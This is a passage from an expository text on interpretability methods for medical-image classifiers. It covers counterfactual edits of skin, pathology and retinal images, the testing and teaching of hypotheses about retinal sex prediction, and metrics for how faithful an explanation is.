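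Colour was also the one attribute the team could test without a generator. They used a formula to shift the colours of 20,260 dermoscopic images and ran the classifiers again. Making the images pinker lowered DeepDerm's scores by as much as 0.17 on average and raised Scanoma's, as the counterfactual images had suggested. This test provides the best evidence in the study because it changed only colour. No reliable tool could change most of the other attributes in isolation, such as an irregular network of pigment, so the evidence for those depends on the generators and the two dermatologists.

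How often the dermatologists mentioned an attribute is a poor measure of its importance, because the count depends on how many images the attribute applies to, what the generator tends to change and how easily people notice the change. A faint texture with a large effect on the score might get very few mentions.

Some attributes also change together. When an edit darkened the surrounding skin, the change could have represented darker skin, dimmer light or a different camera setting. DeGrave and colleagues could not tell which, and they point out that any of these could make a classifier less reliable for people with dark skin. Photographing the same patients under different lights would help distinguish these possibilities.

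### Editing tissue images with MoPaDi

Newer methods often use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into realistic images by removing a little of it at a time. MoPaDi is a system of this kind for pathology, described by Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*. It cuts a slide into small square tiles. An encoder summarises each tile as a list of 512 numbers, $z$, and a diffusion model $D$ rebuilds the tile from $z$ and a noise image $x_T$, which holds the remaining detail. The classifier makes its predictions from the encoder's summaries. To edit a tile towards class $c$, MoPaDi shifts its summary in the direction that raises the logit $s_c$ fastest:

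$$d=\nabla_z s_c(z),\qquad \hat z=z+\alpha k d,\qquad \hat x=D(x_T,\hat z)$$

The constant $k$ adjusts for the length of the list, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Keeping $x_T$ fixed preserves much of the original tile. MoPaDi applies the same few values of $\alpha$ to every tile instead of searching for the smallest edit that changes the answer, so some edits go well past the threshold and others never reach it.

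The team used MoPaDi to study microsatellite instability (MSI), the DNA repair defect discussed earlier, in colorectal cancer. Their classifier had a modest AUC of 0.73, which fell to 0.67 on frozen tissue from 105 outside patients. The team therefore treats the study mainly as an example of how to audit a classifier and doesn't present the edits as findings about MSI biology. Classifiers built on large pathology models do better, but developers would have to adapt MoPaDi to use it on them, because it edits the summaries from its own encoder.

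Three pathologists reviewed 52 series of images, each running from an original tile to its counterfactual, and marked the features they saw at each end. Edits towards MSI broke up the glands and added mucus and solid sheets of cells, and edits away from it did the reverse. Cell-counting software also detected more immune cells in the edits towards MSI. These changes match what pathologists already know about these tumours.

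However, the pathologists chose from a predefined checklist, which made their answers easy to compare but gave them no way to report an unfamiliar feature. The free-text stage of the skin study was better suited to discovering such features.

### Separating tissue structure from stain

Laboratories stain tissue differently, and many of MoPaDi's edits visibly changed the colour of the tile. To find out how much this mattered, Žigutytė and colleagues made two hybrids of each original and its counterfactual. One hybrid had the original's tissue structure and the counterfactual's stain, and the other had the reverse. If the logits are $s_0$ for the original, $s_1$ for the counterfactual, $s_{stain}$ for the hybrid with only the new stain and $s_{tissue}$ for the hybrid with only the new structure, the contribution of stain is

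$$\phi_{stain}=\tfrac12\big[(s_{stain}-s_0)+(s_1-s_{tissue})\big]$$

This averages the effect of changing the stain before and after changing the structure. The formula for structure swaps $s_{stain}$ and $s_{tissue}$. Suppose the original scores −4, the stain hybrid −3, the structure hybrid 3 and the counterfactual 5. Stain then contributes (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 and structure contributes (7 + 8)/2 = 7.5, which add up to the full change of 9.

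Across 108 patients, edits towards MSI raised the logit by a median of 8.9. Tissue structure contributed a median of +7.4 and stain +1.1, which don't add up to 8.9 because each is a separate median. Edits in the other direction changed the logit by −7.6, with −6.6 from structure and −0.7 from stain. Structure contributed more than stain in every patient.

The classifier therefore seems to depend mostly on tissue, but stain also matters. In the single-logit formula from the first section, adding 1.1 to the logit raises a score from 0.5 to 0.75, so a change of stain could decide a borderline case. The split between tissue and stain is approximate, because the software that transfers stain can't separate it perfectly from structure.

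The +7.4 covers glands, mucus, immune cells and everything else in the tile apart from stain, including any fine texture that the pathologists didn't notice. The study doesn't measure how much of it comes from the features on the checklist, so we can't tell how much a simple explanation based on them loses. If those features accounted for only 3 points, a summary such as "more mucus and fewer glands" would be correct but would leave out most of the tissue evidence.

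Three other classifiers, built on different pathology models, also gave higher MSI scores to the images edited towards MSI. This makes it less likely that the edits exploit a quirk of one network. But the agreement could come from familiar features that all the classifiers use, so it doesn't show that the edits captured everything the original classifier relied on.

### Edits that look real

Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, tested realism more strictly, using photographs of the retina and classifiers for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the retina's blood vessels. Their method adds noise to a photograph up to the halfway point of the diffusion process, then removes the noise step by step. At each step, the classifier's gradient moves the image towards the target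 class, and a distance penalty keeps it close to the original.

At a penalty strength of 0.7, 27% of the edits meant to make a diseased retina look healthy failed to change the classifier's prediction. At 0.3, only 6% failed. At 0.2, the edits removed lesions more completely but also redrew the blood vessels. The team chose 0.5 as a compromise, where 14% failed.

To test realism, six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers saw three images at a time, two real and one edited, and tried to pick out the edited one. They succeeded 36.3% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. With an older editing method, the ophthalmologists succeeded 90.4% of the time. In a second test, five ophthalmologists graded real and edited photographs for retinopathy. They were right on 81% of the real images and 78% of the edited ones, counting an edit's intended class as the right answer. The team had chosen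 edited images that more than five people took for real in the first test, so the 78% applies to the method's most convincing edits.

The method did less well on optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section. Ophthalmologists spotted 66.7% of the edits that were supposed to look healthy. These edits filled in cavities caused by disease but often didn't restore the retina's normal thickness.

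These tests measure how plausible the edits look. A realistic edit can still show something other than what the classifier relies on, and the way the team achieved realism makes this a serious possibility. When they guided the diffusion model with their ordinary classifier, the edits added lesions that people could hardly see. They then trained a second classifier to resist adversarial examples. Its gradients produced clear lesions, but its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on healthy and diseased eyes) was 74.4%, compared with 80.7% for the ordinary classifier. The final method uses the second classifier's gradients, adjusted to stay within a set angle of the ordinary classifier's.

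So the lesions in the final images come partly from a weaker classifier. The faint changes that came from the stronger one may have been meaningless noise, but they could also have included real evidence that people can't see. Making the edits visible would suppress both. That may not matter much for teaching students what retinopathy looks like, which is one use the team suggests. For a superhuman classifier, it could remove the evidence that is most important to show.

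### What the generator adds or leaves out

A generator can produce only features it has learned from its training data. Severe retinopathy was rare in the retinal training data, and when Ilanchezian and colleagues generated severe cases, the images usually showed a few scattered haemorrhages, without the heavier bleeding or laser scars found in real ones. If a feature is missing from a counterfactual image, the classifier may not use it, or the generator may be unable to produce it.

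MoPaDi has the same ambiguity. Some of its edits from tumour to normal tissue left the thin membrane around the glands incomplete. Žigutytė and colleagues list this as a limitation of the images, but they also suggest that the classifier may rely more on the overall arrangement of tissue than on fine detail. We can't tell from the edits alone which explanation is right. One could test this by blurring or restoring the fine detail in real tiles and measuring the change in the classifier's score, as Makino and colleagues did with mammograms.

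Retraining the generator is another useful check. When DeGrave and colleagues did this, the new edits changed the same attributes, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain them. But two generators with the same design and training images will probably share the same biases.

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that using a generative model to explain a classifier means explaining one black box with another. Their method works without a generative model. To edit an image classified as healthy, it finds a similar image classified as diseased and a minimal set of that image's pixels that is enough to produce the diseased classification. It then moves the pixel values in a patch of the healthy image step by step towards the values in that set, enlarging the patch if necessary, until the classification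 changes. On brain scans and skin images, the edited images stayed closer to the originals than those produced by generative methods did.

The images this method produces are less realistic, but Kelly and colleagues consider realism unnecessary for an audit. They have a point, since a classifier that reports a tumour because of a small grey rectangle has a fault worth knowing about. But the classifier's answer may change only because the patch looks unlike anything in the training images. Covering parts of an image with grey squares has the same problem. The method also copies pixel values but not their arrangement, so it is poorly suited to showing texture.

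### From an edit to a biological claim

Even a perfect edit shows only what the classifier responds to. In dermoscopic images, darker pigment lowered ModelDerm's melanoma score. ModelDerm had never trained on such images, and it would be dangerous to conclude that darker pigment makes a lesion less likely to be melanoma. The MoPaDi edits add immune cells as the MSI score rises, which fits existing knowledge about MSI, but only experiments on tissue or patients can show whether the DNA repair defect attracts those cells.

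People also have to notice and describe the change. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that human biases could have obscured patterns peculiar to the classifiers, even though the dermatologists could enter any attribute they liked. In *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), DeGrave suggests that classifiers may use such "AI-specific" attributes to predict sex from retinal photographs and race from X-rays. People might be able to learn some of these attributes, but others might be as invisible as the changes in adversarial examples. The retinal sex study described in Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) addresses the problem of learning them.

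None of the three detailed audits examined a classifier that clearly outperforms experts. All five skin classifiers did poorly on the only test collection known to be separate from their training images. Scanoma agreed with the dermatologists most often about which edit looked malignant, but other classifiers were more accurate, so agreement with experts didn't indicate accuracy. The MSI classifier's AUC of 0.73 is weak, and the study didn't test whether pathologists, who normally rely on laboratory tests for MSI, could match it by eye. The retinal study didn't compare its classifiers with ophthalmologists on the same images either.

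Google researchers have tried counterfactual images on tasks that specialists can't do. Lau, Nichols and colleagues (2022) argue in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* that doctors especially need explanations where AI outperforms people. They tested the method on eight prediction tasks using eye photographs, retinal photographs and chest X-rays. According to Google Research, some were established clinical tasks that served as positive controls, because researchers already knew which attributes the method should find.

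Such controls show that the method can recover evidence experts already recognise. A harder version of the red dot test would use a faint texture spread across the whole image. Researchers would add the texture to the images of one class, confirm that the classifier relied on it and that experts couldn't see it, and then test whether the experts could identify it from the counterfactual images.

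## Turning observations into tested hypotheses and teaching them to experts

Someone who looks through a stack of edited images or heatmaps comes away with impressions, such as "the blood vessels look more prominent in men". Nobody can prove an impression like this wrong until somebody says what "prominent" means. Turning it into a tested claim about a classifier takes five steps:

1. Define the feature as a measurement, such as the share of the retina that vessels cover.
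2. Measure it on images that played no part in suggesting it.
3. Correct for the number of features tested.
4. Change the feature alone and see whether the classifier's output changes.
5. Use the feature to predict the classifier's output on new images.

The correction matters because researchers usually test many features at once. A feature conventionally counts as significant if its p-value, the chance of seeing at least as large a difference when no real one exists, is below 0.05. A researcher who tests 14 unrelated features that make no difference has a 51% chance of finding at least one of them significant, since $1-0.95^{14}=0.51$.

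Many studies stop after the third step, having shown that the feature differs between two groups of people but not that the classifier uses it.

### Reading sex from the retina

The most complete example is predicting sex from photographs of the retina. The task has no clinical use, but it is a convenient test of the method because hospitals record patients' sex and ophthalmologists can't see it in a retina. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.97 for a network trained on almost 1.8 million images from Britain and the United States. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, reached 0.93 with about a tenth as many images and software that required no coding.

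A Japanese group tried to do the same with features that a person can measure, such as the angles of the main vessels, the shape of the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the colour of the tissue around it. They combined the measurements $x$ in a logistic regression, choosing the weights $\beta$ that maximise

$$\sum_i\big[y_i\,x_i\beta-\log(1+e^{x_i\beta})\big]-\lambda\sum_j\beta_j^2$$

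The first part rewards weights that fit the recorded sexes $y_i$. The second penalises large weights, which limits overfitting when there are dozens of measurements and a small sample. They scored each eye with weights fitted only to the other eyes, so that its own recorded sex couldn't influence its score.

The result for young adults was an AUC of 0.779, as Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2023) make clear in *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, but other papers often quote it as an accuracy of 77.9%. The group's most recent result is an AUC of 0.804, for 1,653 healthy eyes of people aged 40 or over on the Japanese island of Kumejima. In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their 42 measurements may not capture all the differences between the sexes.

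The gap between 0.80 and 0.97 is not a fair measure of the evidence that people haven't found yet, because the networks trained on far more images, from different populations and cameras. The young adults in the Japanese sample averaged 26 years old, while the people in Poplin's test set averaged 57. A fair measure would require testing a network and the regression on images of the same eyes.

### Hypotheses that failed

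Ophthalmologists had many ideas about what the networks were using, including traces of mascara. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) tested several ideas with their own network, which was right 82.9% of the time.

One hypothesis was that the network depended on a patchwork of light-sensing cells that men don't have. Most women have two X chromosomes, one of which is inactive in each cell, and this could produce such a patchwork. People with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and so no patchwork, which means the network should have classified them as male if the hypothesis were right. It classified 33 of 36 as female, so the researchers rejected the hypothesis. This tested the network much better than comparing men's and women's retinas would have, because it checked a prediction about the network's output.

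Heatmaps had highlighted the optic disc and the fovea, the small pit responsible for sharp central vision. The team marked both on 15,000 photographs, but their sizes and positions overlapped too much between the sexes to tell men from women. The angle between two veins near the disc did correlate with sex. They found no difference in colour, although Yamashita's group had, probably because Dieck and colleagues adjusted the contrast of every image before training, which evened out the colours. A change in preprocessing can therefore change which features a network uses, so an explanation of one network may not apply to another that does the same task.

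### From fourteen hypotheses to five

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) divided this kind of work into four phases in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*. They used separate sets of images for developing the network and getting ideas from it, for exploring the hypotheses, and for verifying them.

In the first phase, they trained a network on only 3,306 images of healthy eyes. Its AUC was 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another. A copy trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance.

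In the second phase, they looked for hypotheses using Guided Grad-CAM heatmaps and a technique that alters a photograph to maximise the network's "male" or "female" output. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc. Guided Grad-CAM did badly when Adebayo and colleagues randomised networks, but that matters less here because the maps only suggested hypotheses, which they tested later.

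The team wrote down 14 hypotheses, each with a direction. One was that the area around the optic disc is darker in men. To measure it, they shifted each greyscale image $G$ so that its average brightness was 0.5, drew a ring $P$ around the disc, and averaged the brightness inside the ring:

$$B=\frac{\sum_{x,y}P_{x,y}\,G_{x,y}}{\sum_{x,y}P_{x,y}}$$

Here $P_{x,y}$ is 1 inside the ring and 0 elsewhere. A second network traced the outlines of the vessels, and software turned the outlines into a graph and counted its nodes and branches. Because cameras differ in how much of the retina they show, the team scaled sizes by the distance between the disc and the fovea where necessary.

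The third phase tested all 14 hypotheses on 100 new images, and the fourth retested the successful ones on another 400. The paper reports nine successes in the third phase, but its results show ten hypotheses with p-values below 0.05. The team didn't retest one of them, vessel coverage around the fovea. Effect sizes in the table are differences between the male and female averages, in standard deviations.

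| Feature | Effect size, 100 images | Effect size, 400 images | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the vessel graph | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Branches in the vessel graph | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Brightness around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Vessel coverage, upper quarter on the temple side | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Area of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
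| Vessel coverage, lower quarter on the temple side | 0.51 | 0.05 | No |
| Radius of the vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |
| Vessel coverage, whole retina | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |

Every effect shrank, most by more than half. This usually happens when researchers pick the largest differences in a small sample, because some of those differences are large by luck. Without the fourth phase, the team would have reported that men have larger optic discs, with an effect size of 0.71.

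The team corrected for multiple tests in the fourth phase with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the $i$th by $m/i$. The fifth of the nine p-values, for vessel coverage, rose from about 0.027 to 0.048, so it only just passed. The published values also match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. One-sided tests are defensible here because the team had stated the directions in advance, but the more common two-sided tests would double the p-values, and vessel length and vessel coverage would both fail.

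### What the confirmed features leave out

Even a confirmed difference can be nearly useless for telling two people apart. If a measurement follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, an effect size $d$ corresponds to an AUC of $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the nodes, with $d=0.30$, that gives 0.58. If all five confirmed features were independent, their combined effect size would be

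$$\sqrt{0.30^2+0.27^2+0.24^2+0.21^2+0.19^2}\approx0.55$$

which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.65. Nodes, branches and length all describe the same network of vessels, so the true figure is probably lower. The five features might account for most of what Delavari's own network could do, but they fall far short of 0.97.

Some of the missing evidence may be the kind this procedure tends to discard. In their study of schoolchildren, Yamashita and colleagues used 54 measurements to predict sex at age 11.5 with an AUC of 0.731. Only five differed significantly between boys and girls, and about three would do so by chance. Including measurements that showed no significant difference improved the prediction. The figures are rough, because there were only 109 children and the AUC at age 9.5 was below chance. But they fit the group's view that networks combine many individually weak signs.

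Testing features one at a time can easily miss such evidence. Suppose 300 independent texture measurements each differ between men and women by 0.05 standard deviations. Together they give an AUC of 0.73, better than the five features above. On 400 images, each measurement has only about a 13% chance of passing even an uncorrected one-sided test, and detecting one reliably would take about 10,000 images. A researcher who tested them separately would conclude that texture hardly matters. Combining them into a single score, with weights fixed beforehand, and testing that score on new images would readily reveal the effect.

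Delavari and colleagues also tested retinas rather than the network. They showed that men's retinas are darker around the optic disc, but they didn't darken that ring in new photographs and check whether the network's "male" score rose. A formula could easily do this, much as DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colours of skin images. Without this test, the network may be using something that merely accompanies the darker ring. Other evidence points to the fovea and the area around it, which the team didn't pursue far. In Korot and colleagues' external test, accuracy was 85.4% for eyes with a healthy fovea and 69.4% for eyes with disease there, and BagNet, a network built to be interpretable, found most of its evidence for "female" around the fovea. Disease can alter the rest of the retina too, so the drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the fovea itself matters.

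A 2025 study, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, has since applied the approach to diseased eyes. Its networks predicted sex as well as or better than earlier networks trained on small datasets. This may mean that diabetic retinopathy looks different in men and women, but the photographs may also have been easier to classify.

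### Teaching ophthalmologists

Delavari and colleagues then tried to teach the features to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images. In each of 100 trials, participants saw a man's retina next to a woman's and tried to pick the man's. They then watched a short presentation on the confirmed features and practised on 50 pairs, with feedback after each. The training took about 15 minutes, and participants then completed another 100 trials.

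| Group | Before training | During practice, with feedback | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Both groups began at chance and improved substantially. Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with sexing day-old chicks, which professionals take years to learn but novices pick up quickly once someone points out the right feature.

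Choosing between one man and one woman is the test that defines AUC, so 65.9% can be compared directly with the networks' AUCs. It is about level with the 0.66 and 0.73 of Delavari's own network and far below 0.97. Equal scores don't establish the team's suggestion that people may have absorbed everything the team had extracted from the network, because a person and a network can each be right two-thirds of the time on different images. Comparing their errors pair by pair would be more informative. Dieck and colleagues made a similar comparison and found no significant correlation between how confidently people and the network classified images.

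It is also unclear how much the named features helped. Everyone who learned them also practised with feedback, and no group only practised, so people may have picked up useful cues from the 50 labelled pairs alone. Scores fell once the feedback stopped, perhaps because the practice pairs were easier or because part of what people learned faded quickly.

An earlier attempt by Dieck and colleagues was much less successful. They put a quiz online with a tutorial on vessel angles, 50 practice images with feedback and 50 test images. The 210 people who finished it averaged 54%, and the best scored around 70%. Participants judged one photograph at a time, which is harder than choosing between two, so the two studies' scores aren't directly comparable. Still, feedback on 50 images doesn't guarantee much learning, which is some reason to think Delavari's features contributed to the improvement.

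### Whether heatmaps help people learn

*From AI to Eye*, a conference abstract by Faghani, Tiegs-Heiden and colleagues, included the kind of comparison group that the retinal study lacked. Their network identified sex from knee X-rays with an accuracy of 0.96, while six readers averaged 0.62. All six then studied X-rays labelled with the patient's sex, and three also saw occlusion maps. Two weeks later, they read 50 new X-rays.

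The six readers' average rose to 0.77. Those who had seen the maps scored 0.80 and those who hadn't scored 0.74. This difference of six percentage points, or nine of the 150 readings in each group, was not statistically significant (p = 0.24), so it doesn't prove that the maps worked. The improvement was significant for the first group (p = 0.006) and not for the second (p = 0.12), but these tests don't compare the groups with each other.

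So the maps may have helped a little, but the readers without them also did better than the initial average. Faghani and colleagues suggest that knowing the task was possible motivated people to learn it. This is a good reason to include a labels-only group in any study of explanations. In the hand X-ray study by Yune and colleagues, by contrast, two radiologists studied labelled images with heatmaps and didn't improve. Sex may be easier to tell from knees than from hands, since the knee readers began above chance.

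Experts can sometimes learn from examples without being given a named feature. Schut and colleagues (2025) tested this with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and plays better than any person. They searched its internal activations for concepts and kept those that were unusual in human games and that a weaker network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters studied positions illustrating the concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves, and then did better on new positions. Four players is a very small sample, but the check with a weaker network is worth copying, because if a second network can't learn a concept from the chosen examples, radiologists probably won't either.

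### How much a candidate feature accounts for

Developers who have a list of candidate features need to know how much of the classifier's performance those features account for. DREAM, a framework from Gadgil, DeGrave and colleagues (2025), estimates this by "removal via balancing", which reweights the test images so that a feature is equally common in both classes and then measures how far the AUC drops.

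Take 100 images of women's skin, 20 with visible hair, and 100 of men's, 60 with hair. Each image gets a weight of one divided by the probability of its sex given its hair. A quarter of the hairy images show women, so each of those 20 images gets a weight of 4, for a total of 80. Each of the 60 hairy images of men gets a weight of 4/3, which also totals 80. The hairless images total 120 for each sex. Hair no longer gives any clue to sex, and the share of performance it explains is

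$$\frac{\mathrm{AUC}-\mathrm{AUC}_{balanced}}{\mathrm{AUC}-0.5}$$

The result is a share of the classifier's advantage over guessing.

Gadgil and colleagues applied the framework to two classifiers. The first predicts sex from magnified skin images with an AUC of about 0.78, and the signals they identified explained about 42% of its performance. Most of that was probably hair, which alone explained about 37% in an earlier version of the analysis. Dermatologists can see hair, so a good part of this seemingly mysterious ability has an ordinary explanation. The second classifier predicts race from chest X-rays with an AUC of about 0.96, and the identified signals explained only about 15% of its performance. By the formula, balancing those signals would leave an AUC of about 0.89, so most of the ability remains unexplained.

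Balancing a feature also partly balances anything correlated with it, so the percentage for hair includes part of the effect of features that tend to accompany hair. The percentages also depend on the test images. Stickers that doctors place near lesions seemed to influence the skin classifier, but only two test images contained one, so the percentage for stickers was close to zero.

Jin and colleagues, in *Feature Attribution for Deep Learning Models Through Total Variance Decomposition*, measure the output instead of the accuracy. Their score for a feature $a$ is

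$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[f(x)\mid a]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)\big)}$$

which is the share of the variation in the classifier's output $f$ that remains when every image gets the average output for its value of $a$. The two measures can disagree. If hair pushed the output up and down but was equally common in men and women, it would explain some of the variation and none of the accuracy. For a developer who wants to know how the classifier behaves, the variation is the more useful of the two, since it includes whatever drives the mistakes. When there are too few real images with a given value of the feature, the method generates them with a diffusion model, which brings back the problem of what the generator adds or leaves out.

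### Trying to prove an explanation wrong

*From Explainable to Explained AI* (August 2025) defines an explanation as a description that lets someone predict a model's output, and it also proposes ways to refute an explanation. Its test case is a classifier that scores small patches of colorectal cancer tissue for risk. Earlier analyses had suggested that aggressive tumour and tumour invading fat raise the score, and that well-organised tissue and immune cells lower it.

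The researchers built a slide viewer that runs the classifier on any patch. They slid the patch across borders between different kinds of tissue and watched how the risk logit changed. Tumour cells mingling with fat raised it from 6 to 11, as the explanation predicted, and similar places gave highly consistent results. Healthy glands also raised the logit, which contradicts the explanation. Immune cells raised it in one place and seemed to lower it in many others. The tool makes such exceptions easy to find, but sliding the patch always changes more than one thing, because it loses tissue on one side as it gains tissue on the other.

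For a broader test, they had GPT-4o, a general-purpose vision-language model, describe 132 patches and then use a written explanation to predict whether the classifier had scored each one high or low. The table gives the AUC of these predictions for all patches and for the 29 with the most extreme scores.

| Explanation given to GPT-4o | All 132 patches | 29 extreme patches |
|---|---|---|
| Camels score high, cows score low | 0.55 | 0.60 |
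| Immune cells score high, tumour scores low | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Tumour scores high, immune cells score low | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| The full, detailed explanation | 0.62 | 0.79 |

GPT-4o did about as well as guessing when given the absurd explanation and worse when given the reversed one, so it was following its instructions. It forecast the scores hardly better with the detailed explanation than with the one-line version. The simplification may have lost nothing important, but it is at least as likely that the test was too crude to detect the loss, because GPT-4o reduced each patch to a few phrases before forecasting, and the researchers counted only "high" or "low". An AUC of 0.62 also means that both versions leave most of the classifier's behaviour unexplained. A fine texture that GPT-4o couldn't see or describe could strongly affect the classifier's output without changing any row of the table.

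### Automating the experiments

Much of this work is repetitive, and researchers have begun to use AI agents for it. MAIA, which a group at MIT introduced in 2024, gives a vision-language model tools for studying another network. The model can find the images that most strongly activate part of the network, generate new images from a written description, edit existing ones and record the results. After each experiment, it revises its hypothesis and runs another. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adds a step in which the agent checks whether its conclusion predicts the network's behaviour, and starts a new round of experiments if it doesn't. That study tested the agent on 130 models built to depend on known attributes, so its conclusions could be checked against them.

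*From Explainable to Explained AI* proposes a similar arrangement for pathology, in which one agent would look for patches that challenge the current explanation and another would remove the parts that fail.

Agents like these could test far more hypotheses than Delavari's 14, but they work through language. An agent can ask for "the same retina with darker tissue around the optic disc", but to test a texture that has no name, it would need tools that change an image directly, for instance by strengthening a chosen feature of a sparse autoencoder. Testing thousands of hypotheses also produces many more findings that are due to chance, and an agent that can query the same images repeatedly will eventually fit its explanation to them. Developers can guard against this by keeping a set of images hidden from the agent and testing its finished explanation on them once.

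## Measuring what a simplified explanation loses

One way to test a simplified explanation is to use it in place of the classifier and count how often the two agree. This is easy when the explanation is a surrogate, such as a short rule, because the rule classifies every image itself. But a rule can agree with the classifier on nearly every image and still leave out everything that makes the classifier better than the experts.

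### A rule that is 98% faithful

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 scans, 100 come from patients with cancer. Experts find 70 of the cancers, and the classifier finds the same 70 and 15 more. Developers fit a simple rule to imitate the classifier, and the rule gives the same answer on 98% of the scans. The 200 scans on which the rule and the classifier disagree include all 15 cancers that the experts missed and the classifier found.

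The rule finds at most 70 cancers, so a radiologist who learned to apply it perfectly would find no more than before. It is 98% faithful to the classifier but explains none of the classifier's advantage. Even the 98% is less impressive than it sounds, because if the classifier flags 300 scans in all, including false alarms, a rule that never flags anything agrees with it on 97%.

If the 200 disagreements fell at random, we would expect them to include less than one of the 15 cancers, but real simplifications probably don't fail at random. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) mentions earlier work by Hooker and colleagues on compressing image classifiers by deleting some of their connections. The compressed networks did worse on a particular subset of images that people also tend to find hard. So a simplified version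 is most likely to lose the cases that experts miss.

Overall agreement can't rule this out. Let $a$ be the share of images that only the classifier gets right and $d$ the share on which the explanation disagrees with the classifier. Agreement on the images that only the classifier gets right can be as low as

$$\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{d}{a}\right)$$

In the example, $a$ is 0.0015 and $d$ is 0.02, so the lower limit is zero. The rule is guaranteed to agree with the classifier on at least 12 of the 15 cancers only if the two disagree on at most 3 scans out of 10,000, an overall agreement of 99.97%.

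It is much easier to measure agreement directly on the cases that only the classifier gets right, which include healthy scans that experts wrongly flag and cancers that they miss. Overall agreement is still worth reporting, because a rule that flagged every scan would match the classifier on all 15 missed cancers. Developers need more than 15 cases, because a rule that matches the classifier on none of them could still match it on up to about 18% of such cases in a larger sample. They also need several readers, because a second panel of experts might find some of the 15.

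The same arithmetic applies to groups of patients. Overall agreement of 98% could combine 99% agreement for 9,000 patients from one group with 89% for 1,000 from another.

### Showing the evidence alone or taking it away

A heatmap doesn't give answers of its own, so researchers test it by editing the image. Let $s(x)$ be the classifier's score for the class it chose, $x^R$ the image with only the cited region $R$ visible, and $x^{\setminus R}$ the image with that region removed. Two common measures are

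$$\text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x^R),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

A good explanation has low sufficiency, meaning that the cited region alone preserves the classifier's output, and high comprehensiveness, meaning that the output falls when that region is removed. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that the two measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

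An invented scan shows how this happens. The logit starts at −2. An abnormal texture in the left patch, the right patch or both adds 3, and a widened duct adds 2. The scan has the texture in both patches and a widened duct, so its logit is 3 and its score is 0.95.

| Explanation | Score with only this visible | Score with this removed |
|---|---|---|
| Texture in the left patch | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Widened duct | 0.50 | 0.73 |

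The left patch preserves more of the output than the duct does, but removing that patch changes nothing because the right patch still shows the texture. Testing only by removal would therefore suggest that the duct matters and the texture doesn't. This bias is serious for superhuman classifiers, because their unfamiliar evidence is often spread widely, while familiar signs are often in one place. Removing both patches together lowers the score to 0.50, so testing repeated evidence as a group corrects the bias.

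A third measure, infidelity, tests explanations that assign numbers. It averages, over many edits, the squared difference between the change in output that the numbers predict and the change that occurs. Suppose one explanation assigns 0 to each of two texture patches and 2 to the duct, and a second assigns 1.5 to each patch and 2 to the duct. If every edit removes one thing at a time, the first explanation predicts the logit perfectly. If the edits remove both patches together, the first is wrong by 3 and the second is exactly right.

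Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. Someone has to decide what the explanation claims, which edits test that claim and how to combine the results, and has to justify those decisions by the explanation's purpose. Averaging over all images is one such decision, and for a superhuman classifier it has the same fault as the 98% figure.

### What replaces the missing pixels

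Each of these tests has to replace the removed pixels with something, usually black. As with the grey squares used in occlusion, the output may fall only because the image looks unnatural.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much this matters for a classifier of breast MRI scans. They used a deletion test, which removes patches from the image, starting with those the heatmap ranks as most important, and records the classifier's confidence at each step. If the heatmap is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, giving a small area under the curve. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the patches in the same order, so a large area is better. When they replaced the removed patches with black, every heatmap method scored between 0.346 and 0.358 on the deletion test, while removing patches in random order scored 0.355,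 so by this test the heatmaps were little or no better than random order.

Because the classifier was a transformer, the researchers could make it ignore a patch instead of painting it black. The random order then scored 0.512, and the best two heatmap methods scored 0.336. The heatmaps did contain information, but the black patches had hidden it. The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans, so the ranking of methods may not hold for more accurate classifiers, but the warning about black patches probably does.

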